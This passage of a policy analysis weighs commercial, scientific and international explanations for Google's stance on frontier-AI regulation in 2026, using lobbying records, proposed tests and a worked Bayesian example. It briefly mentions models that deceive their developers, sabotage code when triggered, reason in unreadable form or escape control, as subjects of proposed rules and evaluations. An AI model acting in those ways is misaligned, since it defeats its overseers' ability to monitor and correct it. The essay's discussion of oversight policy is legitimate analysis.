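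The good outcome depends on the company keeping its side of the bargain. If it can drop the voluntary measures once the campaign has dispersed, the public loses its payoff of 6 and must start campaigning again. Google set a worrying precedent when it removed the weapons exclusion from its AI Principles.

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested a related idea in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). They ran survey experiments on voters, activists and government officials, all of whom might press for environmental rules. Participants read randomly varied descriptions of companies' voluntary environmental programmes, including how much of an industry had joined, and then reported their support for government regulation. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry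 had joined.

The survey was about pollution, and people's answers don't always match how they act on a real bill. But its finding about whole industries is relevant to the accord. Six companies signed together, including most of the leading American developers of frontier models, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that developers were "moving together as one". If the results carry over to AI, a joint promise like this is the kind of voluntary promise most likely to weaken demand for a law, whether or not anyone at Google intended that.

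Voluntary promises can also lead to law. SB 53 mostly made mandatory what several companies were already doing. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and a future Congress might build on it with legislation. So the accord does not by itself show that Google wants to forestall regulation. Google's reported opposition to the Massachusetts bill is stronger evidence, because that bill had a real chance of becoming law.

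### How each explanation reads the sequence

The commercial explanation is that Google took the least burdensome option each time. In July, the alternative to an orderly system was a government that froze models overnight, so an industry-funded body was attractive. In September, Google opposed a state law that required public reports and signed a set of promises that carried no penalties. This explanation fits everything after the essay well.

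The essay itself fits less well, because a company that only wanted to avoid rules had no need to propose a compulsory test for its own models, let alone a coordinated slowdown. Google may have had commercial reasons to do so. The test could apply to Chinese models, and that same month Moonshot, a Chinese company, released one that nearly matched the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google was also behind schedule. Kahn notes that its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, announced in May, was still unreleased because of disappointing results on coding benchmarks, and a slowdown does less harm to a company that is behind. But Hassabis had been working on the plan since before either problem was reported, and he has worried about these risks for much longer. It seems more likely that he meant what he wrote, and that Google could let him write it because the burdensome steps were conditional and far off.

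The best evidence for the research explanation is one sentence of the essay, in which Hassabis proposes making the tests compulsory only after they have proved effective. Someone who thinks the science has to come first would be expected to propose that order. This is close to the weak version of the explanation. The Massachusetts bill is a problem for it, because the bill required testing and disclosure and gave the state no power to halt development, so someone with this view should have liked most of it. Google might have feared that frequent evaluations by unproven methods would give false reassurance. If so, it is strange that Google did not say this in public, since the argument would have been useful to legislators and would have done Google no harm.

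Google's signing of the accord is also weak evidence against the strong version of the research explanation. Google promised to monitor the alignment of its models and to let outsiders check its controls. A company that thought misalignment was too poorly understood for any outside scrutiny would have hesitated to make those promises, even with no penalties for breaking them.

The international explanation can account for Google's preference for a national body over a state law, and for the clause that would cover models from any country. Hassabis also described the American body as a starting point for shared international standards. But that undermines the explanation's third premise, that national rules get in the way of international ones, because he was proposing a national rule as a route to international ones. A state rule could do the same on a smaller scale. And when federal oversight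 fell through, Google helped plan a private body with two American competitors instead of turning to an international one. Six weeks later, it was not among the companies that signed the Paris Call.

Hassabis and Google's lobbyists may have wanted different things. Nobody outside the company knows whether the people who opposed the Massachusetts bill asked him about it. But they must have known about the general idea of outside testing, because Google's white paper had recommended audits in June.

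## Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Most of what Google did in 2026 fits at least two of the three explanations, because Google rarely faced a choice where they predict different decisions. It will probably face several in 2027. Predictions about those choices are more useful if people write them down beforehand, because afterwards they can easily fit almost any outcome to the explanation they prefer.

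The table lists eight tests. The research column assumes the weak version of the research explanation, under which rules on testing and disclosure are acceptable but limits on release are not yet. "Strong" means that a clear answer would be at least three times as likely under one explanation as under another. These ratings are judgments, and reasonable people could rate some tests differently.

| What to watch | Commercial explanation | Research explanation | International explanation | Known in early December 2026 | How well it discriminates |
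|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether resistance follows a rule's cost or its subject | Cost, whatever the danger | Subject: pass-or-fail rules on misalignment meet more resistance than equally costly rules on misuse | Neither; it depends on who makes the rule | Google resisted a duty to prevent misuse, but has published no clause-by-clause comments on a US frontier bill | Strong, given such comments |
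| Whether Google presses for stricter terms once a rule covers all its rivals | No, unless they hurt rivals more | Yes for testing and disclosure, no for limits on release | Yes | No rule covers every rival yet | Strong |
| Whether it backs making the standards body's test mandatory, and by when | Agrees in principle, avoids a date | Says what would prove the tests good enough | Wants it soon, for models from every country | Hassabis backed it, without a date | Strong, if Google accepts a date or criterion it doesn't control |
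| Whether it accepts government oversight of that body | Only if the alternative is worse | Yes, from a technically competent agency | Yes, as a step towards international oversight | Hassabis asked for it; Google later helped plan a private body | Weak |
| Whether it supports a state or national law that copies an international standard | No, if the law is costly | Supports the testing and disclosure parts | Yes | No clear case | Strong for the international explanation |
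| Whether it accepts a cost that rivals do not bear | Only if it brings in customers or goodwill | Sometimes, such as delaying a model with worrying test results | Rarely, for fear of falling behind alone | No clear case with a frontier model | Strong if yes, weak if no |
| Whether it leaves or contradicts a trade group that opposes what DeepMind asks for | No | Yes, if the group attacks testing or disclosure | Yes, if the group attacks a law based on an international standard | It differed from Chamber of Progress on a chatbot bill, but has made no known break over frontier models | Moderate |
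| Whether stronger evidence of misalignment changes its position | Only if the evidence makes regulation more likely | Yes, towards binding rules | Yes, towards faster negotiations | It opposed the Massachusetts bill after a summer of incidents with AI agents, then signed voluntary promises | Moderate |

Government oversight is a weak test because a company that cared only about revenue might want it too. Predictable supervision looked more attractive after the Commerce Department froze Anthropic's models in June. Washington can also refuse to supervise the body regardless of what Google wants, as it reportedly did in September. A more informative test would be whether Google asks for a supervisor again once Congress or the administration is willing to provide one.

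Accepting a burden that rivals don't is weaker evidence of sincerity if the company benefits in return. Hassabis wrote that being designated a "Frontier Lab" would carry "significant prestige", so a better reputation could partly compensate a developer for submitting its models for review. His essay also asks developers to keep their models' reasoning in a form that people can read, which offers a harder test. Suppose a rival found that its models worked much better when they reasoned in a form nobody could read. Google would then have to choose between following Hassabis's advice and keeping up with the rival. Keeping the reasoning readable would be strong evidence against the commercial explanation. Abandoning readable reasoning would be weak evidence for it, because a safety-minded company might also decide that falling behind would help nobody.

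Google's continued membership in a trade group reveals little, since it belongs to these groups for many reasons besides AI. It would be more revealing if Google wrote to legislators that TechNet does not represent its position on outside testing. Such a letter would take almost no effort, so the lack of one is a stronger reason for suspicion than sending one would be for reassurance.

New evidence of misalignment is hard to use as a test because the same incident can change both what scientists believe and what legislators are likely to do. DuPont's 1988 reversal on CFCs is hard to interpret for the same reason. A cleaner test would use evidence that the public ignores, such as a technical result showing that a standard safeguard fails. If Google changed its position on a bill soon after a paper that only specialists had read, fear of public opinion would be a poor explanation.

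### Cost or subject

The first test in the table needs a bill with both cheap and expensive clauses on each kind of danger. These examples are invented, but each resembles something legislators have considered.

| | Cheap for Google | Expensive for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Publish a policy on screening users | Pay damages when users cause harm with a model |
| Misalignment | Report a model that deceives its developer | Pass an outside evaluation of safeguards before using a new model internally |

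Google might resist the expensive misalignment clause under any of the explanations, so its position on that clause would not help tell them apart. The expensive misuse clause is a better test, because Google should oppose it if the commercial explanation is right and be more willing to accept it if the research explanation is right. The cheap misalignment clause mainly tests the strong version of the research explanation, which implies that even a reporting duty is premature. A company interested only in money would have little reason to oppose that clause.

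Comparing Google's position on the same clause in, for example, a California bill and a draft treaty would test the international explanation. If Google opposed the clause in the bill but supported it in the treaty, neither cost nor immature science would explain the difference very well.

The evidence so far leans towards the cost explanation. In 2025 Google reportedly argued that developers should not be responsible for how others misuse their models, which is close to rejecting the expensive misuse clause. Its lobbying on chatbot laws also fits this explanation. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for NPR that Google was pushing for loopholes as it helped states write these laws, and that tech companies wanted to exempt some of their key products. An exemption based on which product contains the chatbot has more to do with a company's business than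 with the danger to the user. But Google may reason differently about a model that escapes its developer's control, which is a very different risk from a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

A company could pass this test insincerely by raising scientific objections to misalignment clauses under its own name and leaving trade groups to oppose the expensive misuse clauses. Outsiders who read only the company's letters would then think it was concerned about immature science. Google did something similar with AB 566, staying officially neutral while organising opposition to the bill.

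One way to test whether an objection is sincere is to see what happens when a legislator fixes the stated problem. If Google objects that an evaluation is unproven, and the sponsor replaces the requirement to pass it with a requirement to publish the results, a sincere objection should disappear or at least weaken. If Google raises a new objection after each fix, the scientific objection was probably not its real reason. A single new objection would prove little, since bills often have more than one fault.

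### A date for the mandatory test

Hassabis wrote that making the tests compulsory "could quickly follow" once they had proved effective. Google could turn that into a commitment by supporting a deadline, or a criterion that someone else would apply.

A law could make safety tests compulsory once they passed an agreed trial. For example, evaluators could secretly give twenty models a known dangerous tendency, such as sabotaging code under certain conditions, and mix them with twenty ordinary models. The tests would become compulsory once they caught at least eighteen of the dangerous models and wrongly flagged no more than two of the others. These numbers are arbitrary, and a test that catches planted tendencies may miss natural ones. But a company that was waiting only for the science to improve should be willing to discuss some criterion of this sort, because it would specify when the tests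 are good enough to require.

If the commercial explanation is right, Google should prefer to leave the criterion vague. If the international explanation is right, Google should care less about the exact score and more about whether foreign developers must take the same test. It should also want the American test to follow whatever standard other countries adopt.

Google could support a deadline without meaning it in at least three ways. It could endorse one in a bill that has no chance of passing. It could accept the deadline and then push for an easy test, since developers would help write the first versions. Or it could accept a modest federal test in exchange for preempting stricter state laws. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that design choices would decide whether a FINRA-style regulator worked, and a company could use such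 choices to quietly undo a public concession.

So the strongest evidence would be Google supporting an independently written, compulsory test in a bill that might well pass, without preemption attached. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of Google offering this support is 0.1 under the commercial explanation, 0.3 under the research explanation and 0.4 under the international one. Seeing it would make the commercial explanation much less likely. The probabilities of not seeing it would be 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, which are too close together to distinguish the explanations well.

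### Stricter terms for everyone

The main prediction of the international explanation is that a company that fears being the only one to slow down should ask for stricter terms once a rule slows everyone. The commercial explanation usually predicts the opposite. Under such a rule, the company no longer loses customers to its rivals by complying, but it still pays for compliance, so it has a reason to ask for weaker terms for the whole industry.

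The EU's Code of Practice is an imperfect early test of the international explanation, because a developer that sells nothing in Europe can avoid it. Google did not ask for anything stricter on loss of control when it signed the code, which is modest evidence against that explanation.

This test is weakened by the fact that stricter terms can also hurt Google's competitors. A ban on releasing the most capable models for anyone to download would harm Meta and several Chinese developers more than Google, which keeps its best models on its own servers. Tests that need enormous amounts of computing power would also favour a company that designs its own chips and owns its data centres. Google could ask for either and sound more worried about safety than its rivals, and it might be right on the merits.

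A request would be much harder to explain commercially if the new term burdened Google at least as much as its competitors. Compulsory review of models that a company uses only internally, which Hassabis's plan did not clearly cover, would be a good test. Google would have to reveal more about its unreleased work and might have to delay it. If Google asked for that rule on the condition that it applied to everyone, the commercial explanation would be much less plausible.

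### A worked example

Two observations from 2026 are enough to illustrate the uses and limits of calculating how probable each explanation is. Each explanation starts with a probability of one third, and all the other numbers are invented.

The estimated probability that Google would oppose the Massachusetts bill is 0.8 under the commercial explanation, because the bill would cost money and make evaluators' findings public. It is 0.5 under the research explanation, since someone who doubts the science might support the disclosure but object to evaluations every four months. It is 0.6 under the international explanation, because on that view a state is the wrong body to make the rule.

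The July essay gets a likelihood of 0.4 under the commercial explanation, because a company trying to avoid rules had no need to propose a mandatory test. It gets 0.5 under the research explanation and 0.7 under the international one, since the plan could cover models from any country and lead to shared standards. Applying Bayes' rule means multiplying the likelihoods in each row and dividing each product by the sum of the products, since the equal starting probabilities cancel out.

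| Explanation | Before | Massachusetts | July essay | Product of the two | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Research | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| International | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.99 | 1 (before rounding) |

The international explanation comes out as the most probable, which may be surprising after Google's absence from the Paris Call, but a modest change to one input would reverse the result. Someone who thinks the essay was good business, because it might protect Gemini from a sudden freeze and burden Chinese rivals, could raise the essay's probability under the commercial explanation from 0.4 to 0.6. The products then become 0.48, 0.25 and 0.42, and the probabilities become about 0.42, 0.22 and 0.37, which puts the commercial explanation first. It leads whenever that input is above 0.525, and nobody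 can estimate how likely the essay was to within a few hundredths.

The choice of observations matters just as much. Google's absence from the Paris Call might have a probability of 0.5 under the commercial and research explanations and 0.2 under the international one. Adding it to the original numbers gives about 0.43, 0.34 and 0.23, which moves the international explanation from first place to last.

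Multiplying the columns is valid only if the observations are independent once we know the motive. For example, if we already knew that Google's motive was commercial, learning about the essay should not change our estimate of how likely Google was to oppose the Massachusetts bill. This assumption is almost certainly false here, and relying on it can mislead us in two ways.

One mistake is to count a single decision several times. Google's June white paper, the July essay and the September plan for a Standards Authority all proposed an industry-funded standards body. Treating them as three independent observations, each with the essay's probabilities, would raise the probability of the international explanation to 0.64, even though the other two documents add little evidence beyond the essay.

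The other mistake is to treat the observations as independent. A company that sincerely wanted outside testing should have been less likely to oppose a bill requiring it after asking for it in public. A company that wanted to avoid rules might have been more likely to oppose the bill, because it could now point to a national plan. The correct calculation for each explanation multiplies the probability of the essay by the probability of the opposition *given* the essay. If the probability of opposition given the essay were 0.9 under the commercial explanation, 0.3 under the research explanation and 0.4 under the international one, the resulting probabilities of the three explanations would be about 0.46, 0.19 and 0.35.

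The arithmetic is more useful for locating disagreements than for estimating Google's motives, which none of these results does well. Two people who reach different conclusions from these observations probably disagree about how surprising the essay would be coming from a purely commercial company, or about how the essay should have affected Google's view of the bill. They can argue about either question directly.

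### What the public record omits

Applying the tests requires knowing what Google asked for, which is harder to find out than what it spent. Companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter, and Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026) is on the standard form, which records the period, the money and the issues, but not whether the company supported or opposed each bill. For the first quarter of 2026, Quiver Quantitative (2026) lists $2.86 million of lobbying on subjects including online advertising, generative AI and patents. The filing gives one total for all of them, so it doesn't show how much Google spent on rules for frontier models.

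Published totals for Google's lobbying differ by source. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that Alphabet spent $5.3 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026 and had 111 lobbyists, while Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Fortune (2026) reports $4.13 million for Alphabet in the first quarter, which brings its half-year total to about $9.4 million. But Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian report based on the *Financial Times*, puts Google's spending at only about $6.5 million for the same six months.

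The difference is most likely because Alphabet files through several subsidiaries and the lower figure covers only one of them. Alphabet spent a total of $13.1 million on lobbying in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Compared with half of that total, the lower figure for early 2026 shows no change, and the higher one shows a rise of more than 40 percent. The 2025 and 2026 figures can therefore support the claim that the race has made Google lobby harder only if they cover the same subsidiaries.

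*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, the most of any large technology company, so Google spent less than that. Google spent $3.6 million in the same quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

Executives' lobbying may not appear in these figures. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* found that Google moved its in-house lobbyists into a new subsidiary, Google Client Services, in early 2020. Google's reports had included the value of its senior executives' lobbying, as most companies' reports do, until the move removed it. If that arrangement still holds, Hassabis's months of private briefings about his plan could have added nothing to the disclosed total. Those briefings probably mattered more to frontier AI policy than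 most of what the filings cover.

A company's access to officials can also matter without leaving anything to report on a lobbying form. For example, Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, says that the White House intervened to spare Pichai and Zuckerberg from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. Election spending is also separate from lobbying. Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, found that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least a fifth of the money given to outside groups for California's legislative races. Donations show which candidates a company supports, but seldom which parts of a bill it wants removed.

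California's lobbying filings show which bills a company lobbied on, but Google can register on a bill without publicly taking a side, as it did with AB 566. Massachusetts records are more useful because lobbyists there must report any position they took on each bill. But "oppose" would not show whether Google wanted the AI rules deleted or wanted evaluations every six months instead of every four.

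Responses to government consultations are better for understanding Google's reasoning, because Google writes them itself and has room to explain. But they exist only when a government asks for them, and Google knows that journalists and rivals will read them. Letters from trade groups discuss particular clauses in detail but don't show which members wanted what. A member that disagreed with a letter might have been overruled, or might not have objected at all.

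Leaked and subpoenaed documents come closest to showing what executives believed, as they did for ExxonMobil. But they are a biased sample, because leakers choose what to leak, courts normally order a company to hand over only what bears on the case, and Google's lawyers can withhold their own advice. A memo in which policy staff weighed a bill's cost against DeepMind's warnings would be better evidence than a decade of lobbying totals. If the memo mentioned only the cost, somebody might still have discussed the warnings in a meeting.

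### Occasions in 2027

Several of the tests can be applied on known dates.

| When | Occasion | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| By 5 January | Massachusetts legislators agree on their bill or let it die | Whether Google asks for narrower AI rules, a clause ending them once a federal rule exists, or no rules |
| Early January | A new Congress begins | Whether Google backs a mandatory test, and whether it demands preemption in return |
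| Mid-January | Massachusetts lobbyists report on the second half of 2026 | Any position that Google's lobbyists recorded on the bill |
| 20 January, then 20 April, 20 July and 20 October | Federal lobbying reports are due | Which AI bills Google names |
| By 31 January | Signatories of the White House accord set minimum internal standards | Whether Google's standards cover models it uses only internally |
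| Early 2027 | The Standards Authority is due to launch | Whether its rules provide for penalties, government oversight and a date for mandatory testing |
| Spring and summer | State legislatures hold hearings on new AI bills | Objections to particular clauses, and any break with a trade group |
| Through the year | Britain chairs the G20 and promotes the Manchester Compact | Whether Google supports national laws that would put the Compact into effect |

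The new Congress is probably the best of these opportunities. The outgoing Congress has had at least 99 bills relating to AI, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, and any that haven't passed by early January will lapse. Sponsors of bills such as the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce them, which gives companies a chance to ask for changes before the text is settled.

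Committees can also ask questions that Google has so far been able to avoid. A member could ask Walker or Hassabis whether Google would support a mandatory test without preemption, what evidence would show that the test was ready, and whether it should cover models that never leave the company. Even a vague answer to a direct question would be a little more informative than silence, and legislators could compare a specific answer with the amendments that Google's lobbyists request later in the year.
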